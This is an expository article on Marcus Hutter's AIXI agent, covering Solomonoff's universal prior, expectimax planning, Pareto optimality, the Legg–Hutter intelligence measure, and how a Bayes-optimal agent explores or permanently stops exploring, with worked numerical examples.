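# AIXI and the objections to how it explores

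## Reinforcement learning in unknown environments, and Solomonoff's universal prior

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an agent that learns to earn reward in any environment whose rules a computer program could express. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced it in a series of papers from 2000 on. It combines sequential decision theory, a method of planning when the probability of every outcome is known, with Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of prediction, which supplies probabilities when none are known. No computer can run AIXI exactly, and theorists treat it as an ideal of what a learner could do with unlimited computation. Much of the criticism of AIXI concerns exploration, which means trying unfamiliar actions to find out what they do. AIXI has no separate rule for exploring, and tries an unfamiliar action only when it expects that doing so will earn more reward overall.

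### The interaction cycle

Reinforcement learning is the study of agents that learn by trial and error from a numerical reward. In each cycle $t$, the agent takes an action $a_t$, and the environment then returns an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$. In an example from Hutter's *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), the action is a limb movement and the observation is a camera image. Rewards may be very sparse. A chess player might get +1 for winning a game, −1 for losing and 0 at all other times.

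An agent facing a red button, a green button and a lamp illustrates the basic terms. The *history* $h_{<t}$ is the record of all actions, observations and rewards before cycle $t$, such as "red, dark, 0; green, lit, 1". A *policy* $\pi$ is a rule that gives the next action, or probabilities over actions, for every history, such as "press green if the lamp was lit last time, otherwise toss a coin". An *environment* $\nu$ gives the probability of the next observation and reward for every history and action. For example, green might light the lamp and give reward 1 with probability 0.7, while red does nothing. The true environment, the one the agent actually faces, is $\mu$.

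The agent tries to maximize its reward over the long run. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) notes that an agent that considered only its next reward would play very bad chess, because nearly every move brings no reward. But an endless sum of rewards can be infinite, and then it can't be used to rank policies. *Discounting* solves this by giving the reward in each cycle $t$ a weight $\gamma_t$, chosen so that the weights have a finite sum. The usual choice is geometric, $\gamma_t = \gamma^t$ for a fixed $\gamma$ below 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, for example, each reward has nine tenths the weight of the one before it.

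The *effective horizon* measures how far ahead rewards still matter. It is the number of upcoming cycles that hold all but a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of the remaining weight. For $\varepsilon$ = 1%, it is 44 cycles when $\gamma = 0.9$ and 459 when $\gamma = 0.99$. Geometric discounting keeps this horizon constant throughout the agent's life, but other schemes let it grow. With weights $\gamma_t = 1/t^2$, half of the remaining weight always lies in the next stretch of cycles about as long as the agent's past, so the agent looks further ahead as it ages.

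The *value* of a policy $\pi$ in an environment $\nu$ is its expected discounted future reward, given the history so far:

$$V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t}) \;=\; \frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\; \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\nu}\!\left[\,\sum_{k=t}^{\infty} \gamma_k r_k \;\middle|\; h_{<t}\right], \qquad \Gamma_t = \sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma_k .$$

Rewards here lie between 0 and 1, and dividing by the remaining weight $\Gamma_t$ keeps the value in the same range. In the toy environment, always pressing green has value 0.7. A policy that earns nothing in its first cycle and 1 in every later cycle has value 0.9 when $\gamma = 0.9$. The *optimal value* $V^{*}_{\nu}$ is the highest value that any policy attains in $\nu$. If the agent knew $\mu$ from the start, finding a policy with value $V^{*}_{\mu}$ would be a planning problem, possibly a very large one, but it would be clear what counts as a solution. In reinforcement learning,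 the agent must learn what $\mu$ is while acting.

### Hidden states, long memories and permanent mistakes

Textbook reinforcement learning mostly assumes that the environment is a Markov decision process, in which the latest observation, or *state*, contains everything relevant to what comes next, so the agent can ignore the rest of the history. In the doctoral thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Australian National University), Leike (2016) drops this assumption and two others that often come with it.

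The general problem first drops the assumption that the agent can see everything that matters about the current state. A shopper in a supermarket, for example, cannot see which items are missing at home and has to remember. No fixed amount of memory is sure to be enough, because an event in the first cycle may decide what an action does in the millionth. Only the whole history is a safe summary of the past. Hutter points out that if complete histories serve as the states, every state occurs at most once in the agent's life. This is a problem for the many textbook algorithms that learn by visiting each state repeatedly.

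The other assumption is that the agent can recover from anything. A video game restarts after a loss, so a learning program can lose thousands of times and keep learning, but a robot that drives off a cliff cannot learn from it. Leike cites a guarantee that, in recoverable Markov decision processes, the reward lost to learning is at most proportional to the *diameter*, the number of steps it takes on average to get from one state to any other. If the environment has a trap, a part that the agent cannot leave and where it can get little reward, the diameter is infinite and the guarantee puts no limit on the lost reward.

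This setting still requires the agent to be separate from its environment and to affect it only through its actions, an assumption that fits a chess program better than a robot whose own hardware is part of the world. The sets of possible actions and observations must be finite. The true environment must also belong to a countable class that the agent considers from the start, and the most important such class is that of all computable environments. Leike argues that this last assumption is weak when the class is that large, because current physical theories are computable.

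### Exploring and exploiting

Even the simplest reinforcement learning problem involves a choice between using what is known and learning more. Suppose a gambler has pulled the left arm of a two-armed slot machine many times, and it paid about half the time. She has pulled the right arm once, and it paid nothing. One pull is weak evidence, so the right arm may well be better, but every pull she uses to find out is one she can't use on the left arm. If she exploits what she knows by always choosing the arm with the better record, she may stay with the left arm for life and never discover that the right one pays nearly every time, because pulling the left arm gives her no information about the right.

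A gambler playing slot machines can learn to play almost optimally in the long run by occasionally pulling an arm at random, and doing so less often as evidence accumulates. Each bad trial wastes only one pull. In an environment with traps, a single untried action may do harm that no later action can undo. How much the agent should explore then depends on what it believes about actions it has never taken, and it needs those beliefs before it has any evidence.

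### Programs as hypotheses

Solomonoff's answer starts with prediction, without actions. A source emits a string of bits, and the task is to guess the next one. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, argue that any inductive problem can be rephrased in this form, including classification and forecasting. They trace Solomonoff's theory to two old maxims that seem to conflict. Epicurus advised keeping every theory consistent with the observations, and William of Occam advised keeping only the simplest. Solomonoff kept every consistent theory and gave the simpler ones more weight.

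He measured simplicity using computer programs. A *universal Turing machine* $U$ is an idealised computer that can run any program. The *Kolmogorov complexity* $K(x)$ of a string $x$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes $U$ print $x$ and stop. A million ones in a row have low complexity, since a short loop prints them. A million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because no program that prints them is much shorter than the list itself.

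Now feed $U$ with coin tosses in place of a program. *Solomonoff's universal prior* $M(x)$ is the probability that the output begins with $x$:

$$M(x) \;=\; \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ begins with }x} 2^{-|p|} .$$

Here $|p|$ is the length of program $p$ in bits, and $2^{-|p|}$ is the chance that fair coin tosses produce exactly those bits. The sum counts only minimal programs, those with no superfluous bits at the end. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, following Occam's preference for simplicity, and every program that fits the data stays in the sum, following Epicurus's rule of keeping all consistent explanations. The prior also covers random sources. Leike cites a proof by Wood and colleagues that $M$ can also be written as a weighted average, or *mixture*, of all computable probability distributions together with a somewhat larger class that the technical definition needs. The weight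 of a distribution $\nu$ is proportional to $2^{-K(\nu)}$.

Learning is then ordinary Bayesian updating. After the string $x$, the weight $w(\nu)$ of a hypothesis $\nu$ becomes

$$w(\nu \mid x) \;=\; w(\nu)\,\frac{\nu(x)}{\xi(x)},$$

where $\nu(x)$ is the probability of $x$ under that hypothesis and $\xi(x)$ its probability under the mixture of all of them. Hypotheses that expected the data gain weight, and those that ruled the data out fall to zero.

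An example with three hypotheses shows how this works. Suppose that on some machine "all ones" takes a program of 2 bits, "a fair coin" takes 3 bits and "alternate, starting with 1" takes 4 bits. (Real programs are longer, but these lengths keep the arithmetic simple.) The weights are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16, or 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7 after scaling them to sum to one. The source emits 1, 0, 1, 0.

| String so far | All ones | Fair coin | Alternating | Probability that the next bit is 1 |
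|---|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 0.571 | 0.286 | 0.143 | 0.857 |
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.750 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.833 |
| 101 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.800 | 0.100 |
| 1010 | 0 | 0.111 | 0.889 | 0.944 |

The first bit fits "all ones" and "alternating" equally well, and both gain weight relative to the coin. The second bit rules out "all ones", which had been the favourite. With each later bit, the coin's weight relative to "alternating" halves, because the coin assigns each bit a probability of only one half. A predictor that always guesses the more likely bit makes one mistake here, on the second bit.

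### How many errors the predictor can make

Leike gives a short argument for why the number of errors is so small. Suppose the source follows a fixed computable sequence, and the predictor guesses a bit wrong. It gave the wrong bit at least as much probability as the right one, so it gave the right one at most 1/2. Each error therefore at least halves the probability that the mixture has assigned to the true sequence so far. But that probability can never fall below the prior weight $w$ of the true hypothesis, because that hypothesis predicted every bit with certainty. The predictor therefore makes at most $\log_2(1/w)$ errors in total. In the example, "alternating" began with weight 1/7, and $\log_2 7$ is about 2.8, so the predictor could make at most two errors. Under Solomonoff's prior, a program of 1,000 bits has weight at least $2^{-1000}$, so the predictor makes at most 1,000 errors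 on its output, however long the output runs.

When the source is random, even a predictor that knows the true distribution $\mu$ makes errors, so the fair comparison is with that informed predictor. If it makes $E$ errors on average over some stretch, Hutter gives a bound on how many more the universal predictor makes:

$$\text{extra errors} \;\le\; 2\ln 2\cdot K(\mu) \;+\; 2\sqrt{E \,\ln 2\cdot K(\mu)} .$$

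For a source of complexity 100 bits on which the informed predictor makes 10,000 errors, the bound comes to about 1,800 extra errors. The number of extra errors can grow without limit, but only as the square root of $E$, so the number per predicted bit goes to zero. Leike shows that even this bound is usually too high, because the square-root term disappears for binary sources whose probabilities stay a fixed distance away from one half.

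The guarantee does not cover every sequence. For any predictor, always choosing the bit to which it gives less probability produces a sequence that defeats it. Against Solomonoff's predictor, such a sequence cannot be computable, or the error bound would fail. The predictor is itself incomputable because it considers every program.

### The choice of machine

A hypothesis that has a short program on one universal machine may need a long one on another. The *invariance theorem* bounds this difference. Any universal machine can imitate any other by running a translator, and if the translator takes $c$ bits, the complexity of any string on the first machine exceeds its complexity on the second by at most $c$. On a computable sequence, changing the machine therefore raises the bound on the number of errors by at most a constant. With random sources, the complexity also appears under the square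 root in the bound, so the difference between two machines' bounds can grow with time, though the difference per bit of the sequence still goes to zero.

The constant can be enormous if the universal machine is chosen badly. Leike notes that for some machines, no guarantee holds for the first million bits, or even the first trillion. But the predictor eventually recovers from even a terrible choice.

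Solomonoff's predictor recovers from its mistakes because the next bit of the sequence appears whether or not its guess was right, just as a forecaster who wrongly announces sunshine still sees the rain. Leike describes this kind of learning as passive, because it observes the data without interfering with how they arise. The halving argument depends on every mistake being followed by the evidence that corrects it. The gambler at the slot machine can't rely on this, since her choice of arm decides which evidence she gets. AIXI faces the same problem. It uses a version of Solomonoff's prior that weights programs that respond to actions, and it plans for the most reward on average across them. In this setting, no invariance theorem limits the harm from a bad choice of universal Turing machine.

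## How AIXI chooses its actions

An agent that knows the true environment $\mu$ only has to plan. AIXI plans the same way, but it replaces $\mu$ with $\xi$ (xi), a weighted average of all the environments it might be in. Hutter (2000), in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, called the first agent AIμ and the second AIξ, which is written "AIXI" without Greek letters. His 2005 book develops the theory at length.

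### Environments that respond to actions

The programs in AIXI's prior take actions as input, unlike those in Solomonoff's prior. Each program reads $a_1$, prints the first observation and reward, reads $a_2$, and so on. Each output may depend on the actions so far, but not on later ones.

Let $e_t$, the *percept*, stand for the observation and reward of cycle $t$ together. Let $\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})$ be the probability that environment $\nu$ returns the percepts $e_1,\dots,e_t$ if the agent takes the actions $a_1,\dots,a_t$. The mixture is then

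$$\xi(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t}) \;=\; \sum_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}} 2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t}) .$$

The weights follow the same rule as in Solomonoff's prior. The class $\mathcal{M}$ contains every *lower semicomputable* environment. A probability is lower semicomputable if some program can print rising estimates that approach it from below, even if nobody can tell how close the latest estimate is. The class includes all computable environments, some incomputable ones, and some that may stop responding, so that the probabilities of the next percept add up to less than one. Including these extra environments allows a single program to list the whole class and makes $\xi$ itself a member.

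Hutter also gives a version that uses only deterministic programs $q$:

$$\xi(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t}) \;=\; \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:t})\,=\,e_{1:t}} 2^{-|q|} .$$

This version still covers random environments, because a program can contain a list of coin tosses in its code. An environment that tosses one coin per cycle corresponds to many programs, one for each possible sequence of tosses. Each toss makes the program one bit longer, which halves its weight, just as each toss of a fair coin halves the probability of the sequence. Hutter shows that the two versions agree up to a constant factor. Agents built on them could still make different choices when two actions are nearly equal in value.

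### Why an action is not evidence

Actions are only inputs in both formulas, and $\xi$ assigns them no probability. Bayesian updating works as it does in prediction, except that it uses the probability of the percepts given the actions. Taking an action therefore doesn't change any weights until the next percept arrives.

Suppose instead that the prior treated actions as more data to predict. It might then include the hypotheses "the agent presses red, and red gives a reward" and "the agent presses green, and red gives no reward". Pressing red would rule out the second and make the agent more confident that red gives a reward, even before it had received one. That would be a mistake, because the agent worked out its choice from the prior and history it already had, so the choice gives it no new evidence about the buttons.

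When Hutter applies AIXI to pure prediction problems, the result is not exactly Solomonoff's predictor. One reason he gives is that $\xi$ is a distribution over percepts and not over actions. He says this is also part of the reason error bounds for AIXI are hard to prove.

### The formula

AIXI is the policy with the highest value in the mixture:

$$\pi^{\xi} \;=\; \arg\max_{\pi} V^{\pi}_{\xi} .$$

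Such a policy is *Bayes-optimal*, which means that it maximises expected reward under the agent's own prior, updated on the history. In Hutter's original version, the agent has a last cycle $m$ and simply adds up its rewards without discounting. Its action in cycle $k$ is then

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{e_k}\,\max_{a_{k+1}}\sum_{e_{k+1}}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\,\bigl(r_k+\cdots+r_m\bigr)\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:m})\,=\,e_{1:m}} 2^{-|q|} .$$

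The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. The sum on the far right takes one particular sequence of actions and percepts over the agent's whole life, up to cycle $m$, and adds up the weights of all programs that would return those percepts in response to those actions. The part of the sequence before cycle $k$ is what actually happened, so programs that contradict it contribute nothing. The bracket contains the reward the agent would receive in this sequence from cycle $k$ onwards.

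The sum over $e_m$ averages this reward over everything that might follow the last action, and the maximum over $a_m$ picks the last action with the best average. The next pair to the left does the same for cycle $m-1$, assuming that the agent will act in the best way afterwards. This continues back to the present, where $\arg\max$ returns the best action rather than its value. (To turn the sums into true averages, one would divide by the probability of the history, but that would not change which action wins.)

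Computer scientists call this alternation of averages and maxima *expectimax*. The order matters because a maximum to the right of a sum can depend on the percept in that sum, so the agent can choose its second action after seeing what the first one did. If all the maxima came first, the formula would describe an agent that fixes its whole list of actions in advance.

Hutter proves that the alternating form gives the same actions as a search over all policies. With two cycles, a policy is a first action and a function that assigns a second action to each possible percept. The best such function assigns the best second action to each percept separately, which is what a maximum inside a sum finds.

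Hutter considers the horizon, here set by $m$, the only significant arbitrary choice in the definition, and expects the choice of universal machine to matter only slightly. No computer can evaluate the sum over $q$ exactly, so the formula defines AIXI but cannot be run as a program. Even without that sum, the tree of possibilities for two actions, two percepts and 100 remaining cycles has $4^{100}$ branches, or about $10^{60}$.

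### One decision worked by hand

Suppose an agent has two cycles left and can press a green or a red button in each. Its only percept is the reward. Green always pays 0.4, while red pays either 1 or 0. The prior contains just three environments:

- red never pays (weight 1/2);
- red always pays (weight 1/4);
- red pays on the toss of a fair coin, made afresh each time (weight 1/4).

For a single press, red has an expected reward of 1/4 + 1/8 = 0.375, slightly less than green's 0.4. An agent with only one cycle left would therefore press green. With two cycles left, it has to work through this tree:

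```
FIRST ACTION: maximum of 0.8 and 0.9375
|
|-- GREEN   average: 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8
|     |-- reward 0.4 (certain)
|           second action: max(green 0.4, red 0.375) = 0.4
|
|-- RED     average: 0.375 x (1 + 0.833) + 0.625 x (0 + 0.4) = 0.9375
      |-- reward 1 (probability 0.375)
      |     second action: max(green 0.4, red 0.833) = 0.833
      |-- reward 0 (probability 0.625)
            second action: max(green 0.4, red 0.1) = 0.4
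```

Pressing green leaves the weights unchanged, because all three environments give the same reward for it. The agent then faces the same one-cycle problem and presses green again.

Pressing red changes the weights. If the press gives a reward, "never" drops to zero, "always" keeps its 0.25 and "coin" keeps half of its weight, 0.125. Dividing by the total of 0.375 gives weights of 2/3 for "always" and 1/3 for "coin". A second press of red is then worth 2/3 + 1/6, or about 0.833. If the first press gives no reward, "always" falls to zero, "never" rises to 0.8 and "coin" falls to 0.2. Red is then worth only 0.1, and the agent goes back to green.

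The same update occurs with deterministic programs. If the coin environment takes 2 bits, including the outcomes of two tosses turns it into four programs of 4 bits, each with weight 1/16. A reward on the first press eliminates the two programs in which the first toss failed, leaving a total weight of 1/8. Hutter describes AIXI's learning as the elimination of programs that no longer fit the history.

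The agent presses red first, although green has the higher expected reward on that press. An agent that had to fix both presses in advance could expect at most 0.8, by pressing green twice, since red followed by green is worth 0.775 and red twice is worth 0.75. The extra 0.1375 comes from choosing the second button after seeing the reward from the first press.

### Pareto optimality

Hutter expected AIXI to be "universally optimal", meaning that it could learn any learnable task and that no other program would learn in significantly fewer cycles. He labelled this a claim rather than a theorem. He expected it because AIμ is optimal by construction, the predictions of $\xi$ converge to those of $\mu$, and Solomonoff's predictor, built in the same way, makes few errors.

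But Hutter showed that the error bound for prediction has no equivalent for agents. Suppose that exactly one action earns a reward, like the code to a lock, and that the code is 20 bits long, which gives about a million possibilities. Each wrong try rules out only one of them, so whatever order an agent tries them in, there is some code it will find only after about a million failures. A predictor facing a fixed sequence of the same complexity would make at most about 20 errors. For agents, the best possible bound in terms of complexity alone grows like $2^{K(\mu)}$ instead of $K(\mu)$. Hutter pointed out that no other unbiased agent could do better, and he looked for weaker properties that he could prove.

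One of these is *Pareto optimality*. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment of the class and strictly better in at least one. Hutter (2002), in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, proves that every Bayes-optimal policy has this property. The proof uses the fact that a policy's value in the mixture is the weighted average of its values in the individual environments:

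$$V^{\pi}_{\xi} \;=\; \sum_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}} w(\nu)\,V^{\pi}_{\nu} .$$

No policy does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in at least one. Because every environment has positive weight, such a policy would have a higher weighted average than AIXI, which has the highest by definition.

Hutter called Pareto optimality a necessary condition for an optimal agent. Leike later proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, so the condition rules out nothing there.

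Hutter noted that one might gladly accept a small loss in a few environments for a large gain in many others. He therefore proved a stronger property, *balanced Pareto optimality*. For any other policy $\pi$,

$$\sum_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}} w(\nu)\,\bigl(V^{\pi^{\xi}}_{\nu} - V^{\pi}_{\nu}\bigr) \;\ge\; 0 .$$

This means that another policy may beat AIXI in some environments, but its weighted losses elsewhere are at least as large as its weighted gains. In the example with the buttons, the rival might be a policy that always presses green:

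| Environment | Weight | Total reward, AIXI's policy | Total reward, always green | Weighted difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red never pays | 1/2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Red always pays | 1/4 | 2 | 0.8 | +0.3 |
| Red pays on a coin toss | 1/4 | 0.95 | 0.8 | +0.0375 |
| All three | 1 | 0.9375 | 0.8 | +0.1375 |

Always pressing green earns twice as much as AIXI's policy in the environment with the highest weight, but its weighted average is lower. The inequality only restates the definition of AIXI, because its left-hand side is $V^{\pi^{\xi}}_{\xi} - V^{\pi}_{\xi}$ by the averaging formula, and AIXI is the policy with the largest $V_{\xi}$.

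The weights also limit how much a rival can gain in one environment by doing worse in another. If it loses in only one environment, its gain in another is at most the loss multiplied by the ratio of the two weights. When the shortest program for the second environment is 10 bits longer, that ratio is 1,024, so a loss of 0.001 in the simpler environment could allow a gain of about 1 in the more complex one. Balanced Pareto optimality therefore protects AIXI's performance mainly in environments that are simple on the chosen universal machine.

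### The Legg–Hutter measure of intelligence

Hutter's first paper already ranked policies by their expected reward under $\xi$, with AIXI at the top. He and the computer scientist Shane Legg later turned this ranking into a numerical score. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, start from an informal definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then define the universal intelligence of a policy as

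$$\Upsilon(\pi) \;=\; \sum_{\mu\in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu} .$$

Here $\mu$ ranges over the class $E$ of all computable environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1. This limit replaces discounting.

The score favours agents that do well in many environments. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would score very low, because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many and Deep Blue can do nothing else. Legg and Hutter argue that it would score below a simple learner that keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation and acts at random a tenth of the time.

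Some weighting is unavoidable, since nobody can give infinitely many environments equal weight. To justify weighting them by simplicity, Legg and Hutter describe a game with twenty $10 notes on a table. A questioner points to each note in turn and asks "Yes or No?", and the player gets the note by answering "Yes". By the thirteenth note, any sensible player has learned to say "Yes". But in this game, the questioner shoots anyone who says "Yes" to the thirteenth. Legg and Hutter maintain that "Yes" was still the intelligent answer, given what the player knew. A measure of intelligence should therefore reward the use of Occam's razor on average, even though it sometimes leads to disaster.

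*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring intelligence by performance across many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as the basis for weighting them.

The dispute over the weights affects AIXI directly, because its top score depends on them. If the score and the agent use the same environments, the same weights and the same way of adding up rewards, then $\Upsilon(\pi)$ equals $V^{\pi}_{\xi}$, and AIXI gets the highest possible score by definition. (The class $E$ is narrower than the class behind $\xi$, so the match is exact only after adjusting one of them.) With different weights, a different Bayes-optimal agent would come first. Legg and Hutter say the connection is no coincidence, since they derived $\Upsilon$ from Hutter's earlier ranking, which he had built to reflect the equations for AIXI. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin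 and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Legg and Hutter, still treats "Universal AI" as the endpoint of a continuum of machine intelligence.

Hutter considered the possibility that AIXI needs no further proof of optimality. Statisticians who study slot machines often put a uniform prior on the unknown payout rates and call the strategy with the highest expected reward optimal. He suggested that AIXI could count as optimal in the same sense, with a prior based on Occam's razor. This argument is only as strong as the case for that prior. In an environment with traps, the prior may determine whether the agent ever tries the action that would correct its beliefs.

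## How AIXI explores without a rule for exploring

Most learning programs explore because their designers gave them a separate rule for it. One common rule makes the program take a random action some fraction of the time. Another adds a *novelty bonus*, an artificial reward for reaching situations the program has rarely encountered. AIXI has neither rule. Its formula counts only rewards from the environment, and its choices could involve chance only when two actions tie for the highest value. Leike warns, though, against thinking that a Bayes-optimal agent merely exploits what it already knows.

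### The value of information

In the earlier two-button example, nothing in the calculation marked the first press of red as exploration. Expectimax already gives an action a higher value if its result allows better choices later.

The *value of information* of an action is the value of the best plan that begins with the action and then responds to the percept, minus the value of the best plan that begins with the same action and ignores the percept. In the example, pressing red and then responding to the result was worth 0.9375, while pressing red and then green regardless was worth 0.775, so the information was worth 0.1625. The first press sacrificed only 0.025 in expected immediate reward, so it was worthwhile. The value of information can never be negative under the agent's own prior, because an agent that can respond to a percept can also ignore it.

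It can be zero, however, if no percept could improve a later choice. This is true in the agent's last cycle, so the same agent would press green if it had only one press left. It is also true of pure noise. Suppose a third button fills a screen with a fresh random pattern and gives no reward. Every pattern is new, so a novelty bonus could keep an agent pressing this button forever. AIXI might press it a few times in case the patterns carry a message, but once it is nearly sure they are random, another pattern would hardly change its beliefs and would not change its plans. Genewein and colleagues draw the same contrast between AIXI, which values exploratory actions only if it expects them to be useful, and a bonus, which rewards novelty or unpredictability for its own sake.

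### How likely the better arm has to be

With a two-armed slot machine, we can calculate exactly when a trial is worthwhile. Arm A always gives a reward of 0.5. Arm B has prior probability $p$ of always giving 1, and otherwise always gives 0. The agent discounts future rewards geometrically with factor $\gamma$.

One pull of B settles the matter. If it pays, the agent stays with B and gets 1 in every cycle. If it doesn't, the agent has earned nothing in the first cycle and goes back to A for the rest of its life, which is worth $\gamma/2$ in total. The value of trying B is therefore

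$$V(\text{try B}) \;=\; p\cdot 1 \;+\; (1-p)\cdot\frac{\gamma}{2} .$$

Never trying B is worth 0.5. The trial is better if

$$p + (1-p)\,\frac{\gamma}{2} > \frac12 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p\,(2-\gamma) > 1-\gamma \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{1-\gamma}{2-\gamma} .$$

The threshold falls as the agent looks further ahead, because a discovery then pays off over more cycles:

| Discount factor $\gamma$ | Effective horizon (all but 1% of the weight) | Smallest $p$ that justifies a trial |
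|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 cycle | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 7 cycles | 0.333 |
| 0.9 | 44 cycles | 0.091 |
| 0.99 | 459 cycles | 0.0099 |
| 0.999 | 4,603 cycles | 0.0010 |

Equivalently, the agent tries B when the expected gain from the information exceeds the expected loss from the trial. The loss, which falls in a single cycle, is $(1-\gamma)(\tfrac12-p)$. The gain is $\gamma p/2$, since with probability $p$ the agent gains an extra 0.5 in every later cycle. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $p = 0.2$, the expected loss is 0.03 and the expected gain is 0.09, so the agent tries B. With $p = 0.05$, the loss is 0.045 and the gain is 0.0225, so it pulls A.

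That second agent will never try B. It pulls A and receives 0.5, as both of its hypotheses predicted, so it still gives B a 5% chance of paying. It therefore faces the same problem in the next cycle and makes the same choice. If B would have paid, then in every cycle the agent earns half of what it could have earned.

The agent is still right, given its prior. Suppose there are 100 such machines, and arm B gives a reward on five of them. Trying B on all 100 would raise the value by 0.5 on each of those five and lower it by 0.05 on each of the other 95. The total gain would be 2.5 and the total loss 4.75.

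AIXI derives $p$ from the lengths of programs. Each extra bit in the program for "B pays" halves the odds of "B pays" against "B never pays", and the threshold for trying B is where those odds equal $1-\gamma$. If these were the only two hypotheses, an agent with $\gamma = 0.9$ would try B when the program for "B pays" is up to three bits longer than the program for "B never pays", and would never try it when the program is four bits longer. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the limit would be six bits. Changing the universal machine can easily alter the difference in length between two programs by more than six bits.

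These thresholds stay fixed because geometric discounting keeps the horizon constant. With weights of $1/t^2$, the horizon grows and the threshold falls towards zero, roughly as $2/t$. An agent that gives B a one in a thousand chance would then try it after about 2,000 cycles. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) cites a theorem from Hutter's 2005 book that covers a much larger class of problems. If the horizon grows without limit, a Bayes-optimal agent eventually learns to act optimally in every *ergodic* Markov decision process, one in which no action can cut the agent off from any state. The theorem does not apply to environments with traps, which AIXI's class also contains.

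### Correct predictions and uncorrected beliefs

The agent that never tries B makes no mistakes in predicting what will happen to it. A theorem shows that something similar holds for Bayesian agents in general. If the true environment $\mu$ belongs to the class and the agent follows a policy $\pi$, then with probability one

$$V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_{<t}) \;\to\; 0 \quad\text{as } t\to\infty .$$

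The value that the agent expects from its policy converges to the policy's true value, which is called *on-policy convergence*. Hutter's 2005 book gives a weaker version (Theorem 5.36), in which the gap shrinks on average over possible histories. Leike proves the stronger form stated above for every policy, including AIXI's.

As with Solomonoff's predictor, the prior weight of $\mu$ limits how wrong the mixture can be, so the mixture's forecasts of what follows the agent's actions must approach the true probabilities. Leike then argues that, because rewards lie between 0 and 1, two environments that give almost the same probability to every possible future under a policy must also give that policy almost the same value.

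None of this applies to actions that the agent doesn't take. Bayes' rule shows why. For two environments $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$,

$$\frac{w(\nu_1\mid h_{<t})}{w(\nu_2\mid h_{<t})} \;=\; \frac{w(\nu_1)}{w(\nu_2)}\cdot\frac{\nu_1(e_{<t}\,\|\,a_{<t})}{\nu_2(e_{<t}\,\|\,a_{<t})} .$$

If both environments assign the same probability to the percepts that followed the agent's actions, the last fraction is 1. Their relative weights then stay the same as in the prior, however much their predictions differ for other actions. For example, a commuter who takes the motorway every day learns accurately how long it takes, but if she wrongly believes that the country road is slower, no number of trips on the motorway will correct that belief.

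In the slot machine example with $p = 0.05$, the agent values the policy "always A" at 0.5, which is correct from the first cycle, and "always B" at 0.05. If B pays, the true value of "always B" is 1, and the gap of 0.95 never closes. On-policy convergence still holds, because the agent never follows "always B". As Leike points out, the theorem guarantees that the agent's estimate of its own policy's value approaches the true value, but not that the policy approaches the best one. If the agent took every action often enough, every action would be on-policy and the theorem would cover them all.

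Beliefs that are too optimistic don't last in the same way. If the agent had started with $p = 0.5$ on a machine where B never pays, it would have pulled B once, received nothing and stopped pulling it. AIXI's own policy always has the highest value in the mixture, and its estimate of that value becomes correct in the long run. So if some other policy would do better, AIXI must be underestimating that policy's value. A belief that is too pessimistic about an action can last forever, because it stops the agent from collecting the evidence against it.

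### An agent that explores and then stops for good

The agent at the slot machine tries B either immediately or never. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) describes a Bayesian agent that explores early in its life and later permanently stops exploring.

The agent can choose a safe action, which always gives a reward of 0.5, or a risky one. In environment $\nu_i$, the risky action gives a reward of 0 before cycle $i$ and 1 from then on. In environment $\nu_\infty$, it always gives 0. The agent assigns a prior weight of 1/2 to $\nu_\infty$ and $\frac{1}{2(i+1)(i+2)}$ to each $\nu_i$, which is 1/4 for $i=0$, 1/12 for $i=1$, 1/24 for $i=2$ and so on. The discount factor is 0.9.

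Trying the risky action in cycle 0 has a value of

$$\tfrac14\cdot 1 + \tfrac34\cdot 0.9\cdot 0.5 = 0.5875 .$$

This is more than the 0.5 from never trying it, so the best policy for this agent includes some exploration. Cohen and colleagues don't work out that policy in full.

Suppose the agent tries the risky action in cycle 100 and gets nothing. This rules out every starting date up to and including 100. The remaining possibilities are $\nu_\infty$, with prior weight 1/2, and the later starting dates, whose prior weights add up to 1/204. After rescaling these weights to sum to 1, "never" has probability 102/103 and "some later date" has probability 1/103.

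To test whether another trial could be worthwhile, Cohen and colleagues make a generous assumption. They suppose that if a starting date exists at all, the next trial will secure a reward of 1 in every cycle. Even then, the value is at most

$$\tfrac{102}{103}\cdot 0.45 + \tfrac{1}{103} \;\approx\; 0.455 ,$$

which is less than 0.5. Waiting doesn't change this. The safe action pays 0.5 in all the environments, so taking it leaves the weights as they are, and the bound is the same in cycle 1,000 or cycle 1,000,000. The agent never tries the risky action again.

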